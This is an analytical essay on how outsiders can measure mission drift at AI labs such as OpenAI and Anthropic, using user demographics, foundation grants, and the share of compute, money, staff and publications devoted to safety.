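Almost all of this evidence comes from the labs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data, and that their published analyses often answer questions the labs chose themselves. The company let three outside groups design studies of Claude use, but ran the data collection itself. OpenAI lets researchers download some of its usage data.

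### Ten times the users and half the share

The mix of a lab's users can worsen even as the lab reaches more people in every group. For example, if total users grew tenfold while the share in low-income countries halved, the lab would have five times as many users in those countries.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 times |
| Share in low-income countries | 10% | 5% | Half |
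| Users in low-income countries | 10 million | 50 million | 5 times |
| Users elsewhere | 90 million | 950 million | 10.6 times |

If the total number of users grows tenfold while the share in low-income countries halves, the number of users in those countries grows fivefold (10 × ½ = 5). It would fall only if their share dropped by more than nine-tenths.

If the mission is to reach as many poor people as possible, the lab has done well. Armendáriz and Szafarz wouldn't call this drift either, because they count it as drift only if a lender crowds out poor clients, and the lab has added 40 million users in low-income countries. But if the mission is to spread the benefits evenly, the lab has moved away from it. A researcher should report both the number and the share, because a lab could otherwise choose whichever looks better.

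Neither figure measures what users receive. If the 10 million users had the lab's best model and the 50 million have a much weaker one, the fivefold increase overstates the improvement.

### Free access, paid access and advertising

ChatGPT has a free plan and a low-cost one called Go, which OpenAI credits with keeping access affordable. OpenAI's usage charts combine these with the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, so they don't show how many people in poor countries rely on the free version. Anthropic's paying subscribers can choose any class of Claude model. In February 2026, about half of their sampled use was of Opus, then the most capable class.

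A better measure would count users by their country's income level and by plan, and track how far the best free model lags behind the best paid one. If that lag grew over several years, the lab's service to people who can't pay would be getting worse relative to what everyone else receives, even if the number of free users kept rising.

Advertising can pay for free access, which helps people who can't afford a subscription. But it also makes advertisers customers, and they generally pay more to reach people with money to spend. A lab that depends on them has a reason to favor users in rich countries and to keep people using the product longer than they need to. Evaluators could track advertising's share of revenue and whether users who attract few advertisers get worse service.

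MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* describes Anthropic as building business software rather than an advertising network. Anthropic therefore avoids this conflict, but perhaps only because it has fewer consumers to support. An analyst quoted in the article considers Claude uncompetitive as a consumer product.

### Business and government customers

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) reports more than 9 million paying business users and mentions governments among those building on its platform. Those business users equal less than 1 percent of the 1 billion people who were using ChatGPT by August. Business customers could easily make up a much larger share of revenue, since most consumers can use ChatGPT for free. A lab's customer mix can therefore look very different depending on whether it is measured by users or by revenue.

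Neither count is a very good proxy for who benefits. A hospital and a call center might each have 1,000 accounts, but the hospital might use them to treat hundreds of thousands of patients better, while the call center might use them to replace most of its staff. A government might use a model to process disability claims faster or to watch its critics. How customers use the model is a better indicator than what kind of customer they are, but labs publish much less about organizations' use than about individuals'. OpenAI's country data, for example, cover only plans that individuals generally manage for themselves.

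### What use does for people

OpenAI says its adoption figures show "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". Repeated use is some evidence that a product helps its users, but it isn't conclusive, since people also return to products that waste their time. The figures also don't cover harm to people who don't use the product.

The same amount of use can also do more good for some people than for others. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, a study of conversations with a free chatbot, found that schooling was the main use in low-income countries, while leisure use was more common in richer ones. Counting messages gives a student's question in Malawi the same weight as a request for a joke in Denmark, so it may understate the benefit to poorer countries.

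People who started using AI early may get more out of each conversation. Anthropic found that conversations by users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed than those by newer users, after controlling for task, country and model. If practice explains this difference, countries that adopt AI late will benefit less from the same access for a while. But Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results may have quit before Anthropic could count them.

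The available data show workers' exposure to AI more clearly than whether it benefits or harms them. Anthropic estimates that in about 49 percent of occupations, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses Anthropic's data to estimate how much labor cost AI saves and how the savings are spread across occupations. It also finds that AI use broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. But a saving in labor cost can mean a shorter day for a worker, a higher profit for an employer or a lost job. To tell which, researchers would have to link AI use to wages and employment.

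### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and giving

OpenAI can also benefit people through its Foundation's grants, even if they never use ChatGPT. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's stake in the business was worth about $167 billion, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The stake consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The nonprofit had started the year with about $14 million.

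The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the nonprofit gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024, and the new tax filing shows about $41 million for 2025. In October 2025 the Foundation pledged $25 billion, without a time frame, for curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. In March 2026 its board chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest "at least $1 billion" over the next year, partly as a start on the larger pledge.

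By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. It has kept its March promise about four months early if commitments count, but has not yet kept it if only payments do.

As in the example of users, the amount has risen sharply but looks small as a share of the total. The $1 billion is about 0.6 percent of the Foundation's stake, and at $1 billion a year the Foundation would take 25 years to spend $25 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, but if it were, US law would require it to distribute roughly 5 percent of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion. *USD1 billion is not enough*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that everyone should regard the amount as far too small.

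That standard seems right in the long run but harsh for the first year. The stake is almost entirely in one company, and the Foundation can't spend it without selling or borrowing against it. The Foundation was also still hiring the people who would run its programs. If it is still giving away less than 1 percent a year in 2030, that will be much stronger evidence of drift.

Comparisons with the nonprofit's early years are also difficult. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year it created its for-profit arm. The nonprofit was itself the lab in 2018, so the fall probably reflects research moving into the new company more than any loss of generosity.

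Who receives the money matters as well as the total. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the Foundation gave $50 million in October to 163 nonprofits, all in the United States. That is a narrow group for a mission to benefit all of humanity, but these grants are only about a twentieth of the $1 billion. The Foundation also lists a project on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers, and Taylor describes plans to fund open health data for researchers everywhere. Sorting grants by the recipient's address would miss most of the people that open data might help.

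Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor whom Beaty quotes, warns that people tend to focus on the financial side. He thinks it matters equally whether the product itself serves humanity, but tax forms are poorly suited to showing that.

### Benefits that never appear in the data

A lab could object that all these measures miss the greatest benefit it might provide, which is helping to prevent a catastrophe. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 8 million lives in expectation. Usage reports would not show this benefit. Worse, a lab that held back a dangerous model would lose users, so its caution would look like a failure to serve people.

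The objection is correct about usage data, but it doesn't show that a lab has provided this benefit. A year could pass without a catastrophe because the lab prevented one or because there was never much danger. Nobody can measure a change of a tenth of a percentage point in such a risk. Usage data would also miss the harm if the lab had raised the risk by pushing its rivals to move faster. Without other evidence, a lab could use the same argument to excuse any decline in what it visibly does for people.

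Outsiders can look for work that would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, much as they can check a fire department's inspections without knowing which fires those prevented. They can also check whether a lab gives the risk the same importance with every audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's reading of a document written to sell shares, so it is weak evidence about what the company will do. The share of its computing power, money and staff that a lab devotes to preventing a catastrophe would be stronger evidence.

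## Compute, money and staff devoted to safety

A lab's *safety share* is the fraction of its compute (the processing power of its AI chips), money or staff that goes to safety work. Researchers disagree about what to count as safety work and what to include in the total, so two careful people could report very different shares for the same lab in the same year.

### What counts as safety work

In July 2026 Anthropic was hiring experts in sensitive fields, at salaries in the middle to upper $200,000s, to keep its models from giving out harmful information. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) said such experts stress-test the company's systems and strengthen its defenses before a model goes live. This is safety work, but it is weak evidence of commitment to a mission, because a company that cared only about profit would also want to stop its chatbot from explaining how to make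 a nerve agent.

Leaving the work out would be odd too, because it also protects people who never use Claude.

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety work from forward-looking safety research. Immediate product safety work includes training models with human feedback and preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Forward-looking research includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and building misaligned models to study them.

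This distinction matters because a filter that checks every message uses more compute whenever customers send more messages. Suppose filters use 2 percent of the compute that serves customers, and the business grows tenfold. The lab's "safety compute" also grows tenfold, although nobody at the lab has decided to do more for safety. If safety is defined broadly enough to include these filters, changes in safety compute partly reflect changes in sales.

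Even under the narrow definition, some research serves more than one purpose. OpenAI lists a project called Automating Alignment among its safety work, but a system that could do research on making AI follow human intentions could probably do other AI research too. It seems best to report product safety and forward-looking research separately and to keep the definitions fixed from year to year. Otherwise a lab could raise its safety share by relabeling a team.

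### Research alone or the whole business

The total is just as contested. Labs use compute for research and development (R&D), which includes training new models, and for inference, or running finished models for users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference.

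The choice of total can create a trend where there is none. Suppose each lab gave exactly 5 percent of its R&D compute to safety and none of its inference compute:

| Lab and year | R&D as a share of all compute | Safety as a share of R&D compute | Safety as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | 5% | 3.7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | 5% | 3.0% |

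The share of OpenAI's total compute devoted to safety would fall by a third because a larger part of its compute went to serving users. Anthropic would look more committed than OpenAI in 2025, though both made the same choice about research.

For judging a lab's research priorities, safety compute is better measured as a share of R&D compute than of all compute, because researchers could use the same chips to make models either safer or more capable. But a lab also chooses how much compute to devote to customers, and dividing by R&D compute alone would hide a shift from research to serving them. That shift is relevant to measuring mission drift as Ebrahim and colleagues define it, in which financial aims come to outrank the social mission.

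The spending figures are rough. OpenAI's 2024 numbers come from documents that investors received that September, so the last quarter is a projection. OpenAI also spread its research compute costs over several years, and Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two. The Anthropic figures come from press reports in December 2025 of its projections for that year.

Even good figures for R&D would not show how much goes to safety. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. The other 90 percent went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D. Safety research is part of that 90 percent, and outsiders cannot separate it from the rest.

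### How much compute the labs have

Epoch AI measures compute as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It made these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Lab | Central estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | OpenAI's own figures for the electrical power of its data centers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's total, less a rough estimate of its other uses |
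| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity |

These ranges make any estimate of a lab's safety share uncertain. If Google DeepMind gave the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to safety, that could be anywhere from 2 to 5 percent of its compute. Part of the uncertainty arises because the lab shares compute with the rest of Google. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You notes that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes running the lab's Gemini models for companies. The rest is split between the lab and products such as recommendation systems.

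The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic aren't quite comparable either. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run the labs' models for their own customers. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains, Anthropic pays for that compute, so its estimate includes it. OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's, and OpenAI's estimate probably leaves it out. Adding it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 percent, lowering a 3 percent safety share to 2.4 percent.

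The growth of OpenAI's computing capacity is clearer than its exact level, because the company disclosed its power capacity for three years in a row. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more with the same power, so Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew roughly 17-fold over the two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to about 1.74 million.

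At that rate of growth, a lab can expand its safety work quickly while its safety share collapses, just as it can gain users in poor countries while their share of all users falls. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its safety share, but suppose it was 10 percent at the end of 2023 and safety compute then grew fivefold:

| | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute, in H100 equivalents | 103,000 | 1,743,000 | About 17 times |
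| Safety compute | 10,300 | 51,500 | 5 times |
| Safety share | 10% | About 3% | Down by 70% |

In this hypothetical, a safety researcher at OpenAI would have five times as many chips as before, but an outsider who saw only safety's share of compute would think the company had drastically cut its safety work.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's two leaders stepped down and OpenAI disbanded it. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI never gave the team the promised resources.

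The pledge gives a number, but its wording leaves unclear how much compute the team would get and when. "Secured" might mean only chips that were already running, or it might include chips OpenAI had contracted to receive later. "To date" limits the pledge to compute secured by July 2023, so it did not promise a fifth of what OpenAI secured later. "Over four years" could mean that the team would have its chips for the whole period, or that OpenAI would spread a smaller total across it.

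Epoch AI's estimates show roughly how much the wording matters. They don't cover July 2023, so the calculation below uses OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year. Contracts for later delivery could increase the first two amounts.

| Reading of the pledge | H100 equivalents in use at the end of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute by then |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, for all four years | 20,600 | 1.2% |
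| A fifth of one year's use of that capacity, spread evenly over four years | 5,150 | 0.3% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 349,000 | 20% |

The largest amount is nearly 70 times the smallest. On the first reading, which is probably the most natural, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still had a safety share of about 1 percent two years later.

In the summer of 2024, Altman restated the pledge as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as what OpenAI had said a year earlier, but the terms had changed. The earlier pledge was for research on controlling very capable AI, whereas the new one covered safety work across the company, which might include product filters. The new version also dropped the words "to date" from the total, so the total could be far larger. How easily OpenAI could meet the new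 pledge depended on the definitions it chose.

Fortune's report is fairly good evidence that the team didn't get the compute it expected. The pledge had no schedule, so OpenAI might have replied that most of the compute was due in the later years, but it disbanded the team before then. Outsiders can't tell whether the company as a whole has kept the pledge. They could have checked if OpenAI had promised a stated number of chip-hours each year and had someone outside the company confirm delivery.

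### Money

Money should be easier to trace than compute, because companies publish audited accounts once they sell shares to the public. R&D World, a trade magazine, puts Anthropic's R&D spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the ongoing R&D spending of any of the seven large drug companies it used for comparison. One percent of that total is about $97 million.

On the first page of its prospectus, Anthropic describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. US securities rules require a company to report its total R&D expense, but not a separate figure for safety. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely, and his list of ten main findings doesn't include a safety budget. He would probably have found such a figure interesting, but its absence from his list is only weak evidence that the prospectus lacks one.

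Investors learn much more about what Anthropic will spend on computing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing discloses $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Comparing a year's safety budget with either number would be unfair because Anthropic will pay these sums over many years, and its safety spending will presumably change too.

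A researcher measuring the share of OpenAI's budget that goes to safety should record the OpenAI Foundation's grants separately. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI answered a question about keeping advanced AI controllable partly by pointing to these grants, which will support independent testing and basic safety research. The grants could do a lot of good, but including them in the company's safety share would obscure how it divides its own budget, and the share could rise while the company's own researchers got less.

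### Job openings and headcount

Hiring is easier to observe than spending because companies have to advertise jobs. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles the labs had open in early March 2026.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
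| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Technical roles that help customers adopt AI (part of the sales figure), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. According to the study, 21 openings for chip development made up 3 percent of OpenAI's listed roles, which implies a total of roughly 700. That would mean OpenAI was advertising about 200 sales jobs and about 50 research jobs.

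The job postings are evidence of where the companies were growing, but they don't show that either was doing less research. Denain and Hutcheson warn that postings describe jobs a company wants to fill, not the people it already has. One listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. A company that has only recently begun to sell on a large scale will also need many salespeople at once, while it may already have the researchers it needs.

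Job openings change the makeup of a large staff slowly. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, 200 of them in safety, and hires 500 more, 25 of them in safety. Safety accounts for just 5 percent of the new jobs, but its share of all staff falls only from 10 percent to 9 percent.

Research openings are also a poor proxy for safety openings. Most research jobs at a lab may have nothing to do with safety, and some safety jobs are in engineering or policy. Comparisons with Google DeepMind are harder still, because Google's existing sales staff sell Gemini and the lab has little need to advertise sales jobs itself. A researcher could count safety openings each month, under one definition, using a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings listed among the databases on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That count would be more relevant to drift than the share of sales jobs.

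Outsiders have also tried to count safety staff. Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, and concluded that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people (3.4 percent) working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

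The summary puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200 and xAI's at two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. This seems low for two labs with several safety teams each, which suggests that the count used a narrow definition or missed people. The summary also notes that the column's definition of a safety role is unclear. The 3.4 percent figure is therefore useful mainly as an order of magnitude. Even if the true share were three times as high, about nine in ten employees would work on something other than safety.

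An earlier count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, found 604 full-time technical safety staff across the field, including nonprofits. Such counts are often estimated from published research, so a lab that stops publishing can appear to have shrunk its safety team.

Labs could easily disclose how many people work on safety. The Future of Life Institute's survey asked each company for the approximate number of researchers and engineers on its technical safety teams, counting each person once. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a figure, "10+", and its team works on immediate product safety. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects but gave no numbers. Anthropic listed teams for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and testing for severe dangers, "and more", and Meta also named its teams, but neither gave numbers. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind.

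A lab might reasonably keep its headcount from competitors, although employees' public profiles already reveal much of it. The missing numbers don't show that the teams are small, but without them outsiders have no baseline. If OpenAI or Anthropic halved its safety staff next year, the same answer to the survey would still be accurate.

### Teams OpenAI has dissolved

Without headcounts, people tend to watch what happens to whole teams. OpenAI has dissolved at least three that worked on safety or its mission. Bloomberg reported the first case in May 2024, CNBC the second in October 2024, and TechCrunch the third in February 2026.

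| Team | What it did | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Researched how to control AI much smarter than people | Disbanded in May 2024 | It was integrating the group more deeply across its research |
| AGI Readiness | Advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence | Disbanded in October 2024, with its staff moving to other teams | It supported the team leader's decision to do policy research elsewhere |
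| Mission Alignment | Explained the mission to employees and the public | Disbanded by February 2026, with its staff moving to other teams | This was a routine reorganization at a fast-moving company |

The list doesn't clearly show a steady retreat. The third team mostly communicated the mission, so it counts as a safety team only under a very broad definition. OpenAI's explanation for the first is also plausible in principle, since safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may influence it more than a separate group whose papers nobody has to read.

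Some evidence suggests that the research survived. One of Superalignment's goals was to build an AI system that could do alignment research, and two years later OpenAI's answer to the survey included Automating Alignment and a project on safety oversight and control. OpenAI either kept part of the team's agenda or returned to it. The survey doesn't show whether the work has more or fewer people and chips than it did in 2023.

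Dissolving a team also makes its resources harder to track. Superalignment had named leaders and a promised amount of compute, and its members could tell whether they received it. Once OpenAI spread the work across the company, no single group could check. The departure of both leaders makes it less convincing that OpenAI reorganized to strengthen the work, since a company with that aim would normally try to keep the people who led it. For AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, dissolving the team is weak evidence of drift unless the number of people doing the work also fell.

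### Whether share or level is the better test

Whether the share or the level of safety work matters more depends on how the cost of safety grows as the lab does.

Some safety work has a nearly fixed cost. Testing whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus costs about the same whether a million people will use the model or a billion. A better method for detecting deception may work on many models. For work like this, the right measure is the absolute amount of resources devoted to it, and a lab with 17 times as many chips doesn't need to do 17 times as much.

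Other safety work has to grow with the business. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors all standard internal use of its coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. It said one of its most capable models reviews the agents' actions and reasoning. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Unless monitoring becomes more efficient, its compute would have to double about as often to keep the same coverage. If it grew more slowly, compute for monitoring could rise while protection declined.

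The share devoted to safety is also hard to maintain during rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. To keep its share steady, Anthropic would have to quadruple its safety compute each year too. A lab can do that by reassigning chips, but quadrupling the number of good safety researchers each year would be much harder, since there may not be enough of them to hire. A falling share of staff is therefore weaker evidence of drift than a falling share of compute.

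The share of R&D compute devoted to forward-looking safety research is probably the best single measure of a lab's priorities, because customer growth doesn't distort it and the lab controls both safety compute and total R&D compute. It should come with the absolute amount of safety compute. If that amount falls while total R&D compute grows, the lab is crowding out safety work much as a drifting lender crowds out poor clients, and most definitions of drift would count this. If the amount rises while the share falls, the lab may have run out of useful safety projects, or it may have decided that other research mattered more. An outsider could start to tell these two explanations apart by asking the lab's safety researchers whether they had requested more chips and been refused.

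## The share of published research that is about safety

Outsiders rarely learn how many chips or people a lab gives to safety, but they can read what it publishes. To measure the safety share of a lab's publications, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Collect what the lab published in each period, from its website, a database of papers or conference proceedings.
2. Classify each item as safety or something else, by hand or with a language model.
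3. Divide the safety items by the total for each period, then estimate the trend and its uncertainty.

### A result that contradicted the labs' reputations

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, applied this method to all three labs. Its author collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. The author gave Google's Gemini model only the titles and used it to estimate the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities (making models better at tasks) or something else. The author then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend line for each lab, made of straight segments so that its slope could change.

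The share of published research that is about safety fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. This surprised the author, because people who worry about AI safety generally rank Anthropic above the other two. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, and that someone who judged only current output might rank it equal with OpenAI.

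The author also listed several weaknesses. The biggest is that the analysis counts every item equally, although a paper in Google DeepMind's index differs from a post on a company's front page. OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for posting than Anthropic. Anthropic's research mix might not have changed, because the people behind products such as Claude Code, its coding tool, may just have become more vocal. The labs' 90 percent confidence intervals also overlap or nearly do, though the author still considers Anthropic's decline "very robust".

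The collection step also left out Anthropic's separate alignment website, the only place where many of its safety posts appear. If the company moved more of its safety posts there over time, the safety share on its main blog would fall even if its research stayed the same. The author agreed that a second version of the analysis should include that website's posts.

The count of 59 OpenAI posts also looks incomplete. Wilfley and colleagues report that by July 2025 OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles on its website as "Ethics & Safety". If 59 were the full total, nearly nine in ten of OpenAI's research posts would have carried that tag, which is implausible.

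### What six posts a year can show

OpenAI published 59 posts over ten years, or about 6 a year. If 3 of the 6 posts in one year are about safety, the share is 50 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 12 to 88 percent. If each post had a 12 percent chance of being about safety, a lab publishing 6 posts a year would publish 3 or more safety posts in about one year out of 40. If the chance were 88 percent, it would publish 3 or fewer about as rarely.

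| Safety posts | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| 30 of 60 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| 300 of 600 | 50% | 46% to 54% |

Comparing two such years is even riskier. If a lab publishes 6 posts a year and its underlying share stays at 50 percent, the number of safety posts will still drop by 2 or more from one year to the next about 19 percent of the time. A drop from 4 to 2 would halve the published share.

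A lab's posts aren't a random sample, so reporting that exactly half of them were about safety doesn't require an interval. The interval matters when the posts serve as a proxy for the lab's priorities, because accidents of timing affect which posts come out in a given year. A trend fitted to all ten years is more reliable than a comparison of two, but its interval still doesn't account for errors from posts that the researcher missed or misclassified. With 6 posts, one wrong label changes the share by 17 percentage points.

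### Larger counts

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development that the three labs published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classified papers by hand, reading titles and abstracts, and the rest of a paper when they were unsure, so their labels should be better than labels based on titles alone. But they collected only safety papers, so their study doesn't show what share of the labs' published research is about safety.

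Even careful readers can classify only the papers their search finds. Delaney and colleagues first published a lower count because an error in their code had excluded relevant papers. After the correction, a commenter on *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a post about the study, reported that the dataset still missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. The search had covered only papers that the labs linked on their websites or whose titles contained certain keywords.

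In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the number of safety papers with the total number of papers on generative AI. They combined a citation database with papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and used language models to classify the papers. Of 2,540 papers from five companies, 383 (15 percent) were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent at six universities. (Their table gives the company total as 2,157, but its rows add up to the full sample only if that number excludes the safety papers.) They also weighted papers by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. With this weighting, the companies' share was 16 percent and the universities' was still 12 percent.

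These figures pool five companies and more than five years, so they can't show a trend at any one lab. Google DeepMind accounts for nearly two-thirds of the companies' adjusted total and Anthropic for about 4 percent, so the pooled share wouldn't have changed much even if Anthropic had stopped publishing safety research.

Two larger studies provide a baseline for the whole field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three.

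| Safety share of accepted papers | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 8.3% | Not covered |

The two studies agree closely, but they are not very independent. They cover three of the same conferences, both used DeepSeek models to classify titles and abstracts, and both defined safety narrowly, around highly capable AI. Still, classification errors are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

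None of these studies confirms or refutes the January result, because none gives each lab's safety share year by year. The conference counts do help interpret it. If OpenAI's share really rose, it may have risen with the rest of the field, while a real decline at Anthropic would go against the trend. The three-conference study found Google DeepMind researchers on 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, but it didn't count the labs' other papers. It also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

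### When the share and the work move in opposite directions

A lab's safety share depends as much on what else it publishes as on its safety research. Suppose a lab publishes 20 safety items and 80 others in one year, and then does one of two things:

| | Safety items | Other items | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Later, if it keeps most capabilities research secret | 15 | 20 | 43% |
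| Later, if it posts many product announcements | 30 | 170 | 15% |

The share more than doubles in the case where the lab publishes less safety work, and falls in the case where it publishes more.

Secrecy of this kind is a realistic concern. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), a study of five AI conferences, found that industry's share of papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined since. It suggests that what companies still publish may no longer give them a competitive edge. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They mention competition and the lab's new role in building the Gemini models as possible reasons. A rising safety share at DeepMind could simply mean that the lab publishes less of its other work.

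Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with chatbots. Labs can release such work without helping rivals build better language models, so it stays in the total of published research while the most commercially valuable work drops out. Outsiders would need to know about a lab's secret research to see how it divides its effort on its most advanced models.

Labs also withhold safety research, and Delaney and colleagues give several reasons. A safety technique may also improve a product, which makes it worth hiding from competitors. A paper on how to stop attacks on a model may help attackers. Writing a paper also takes time that researchers may prefer to spend on other things. Interpretability work is relatively harmless to publish, so it probably makes up a larger share of published safety research than of all the safety research labs do. According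 to the January analysis, safety researchers at Google DeepMind said that permission to publish had become harder to get, though this account is secondhand.

Product announcements are easier to deal with because a researcher can leave them out. Strauss and colleagues excluded promotional posts, posts that only repeated a paper, and system cards, which labs publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. System cards can contain a lot of safety testing, so leaving them out also removes some safety work.

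Differences in what counts as one item are harder to fix. Delaney and colleagues included one of Anthropic's informal research updates because Anthropic called it a paper on its website. The commenter who criticized their dataset pointed to Google DeepMind blog posts of a similar standard that they had left out. Delaney and colleagues deferred to each company's own description, which is consistent but rewards a company for calling more things papers.

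Items also differ greatly in importance. Strauss and colleagues found that their data lacked the full version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. A simple count would give that paper the same weight as a short blog post. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* was going to include safety researchers' quality scores for each paper, but its compiler dropped the plan, mainly because scorers seemed hard to find. The compiler also argued that a smaller lab deserves more credit for the same amount of safety research.

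### What the safety label covers

Researchers disagree about which harms belong under "safety". Strauss and colleagues include bias and privacy, while Silva puts most of that work in a separate ethics category. In 2025, Silva counted 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers. Counting both as safety would raise the safety share from 6.4 to about 12 percent.

Silva mainly argues that the narrow label leaves out people whom AI already harms. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the classification rules put most research on social bias in the ethics class. But the finding still matters for a lab whose mission is to benefit everyone. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' attention to bias had declined while their work on alignment and testing grew. Under a narrow definition, a lab that replaced bias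 research with alignment research would raise its safety share, even if it did less for people facing discrimination.

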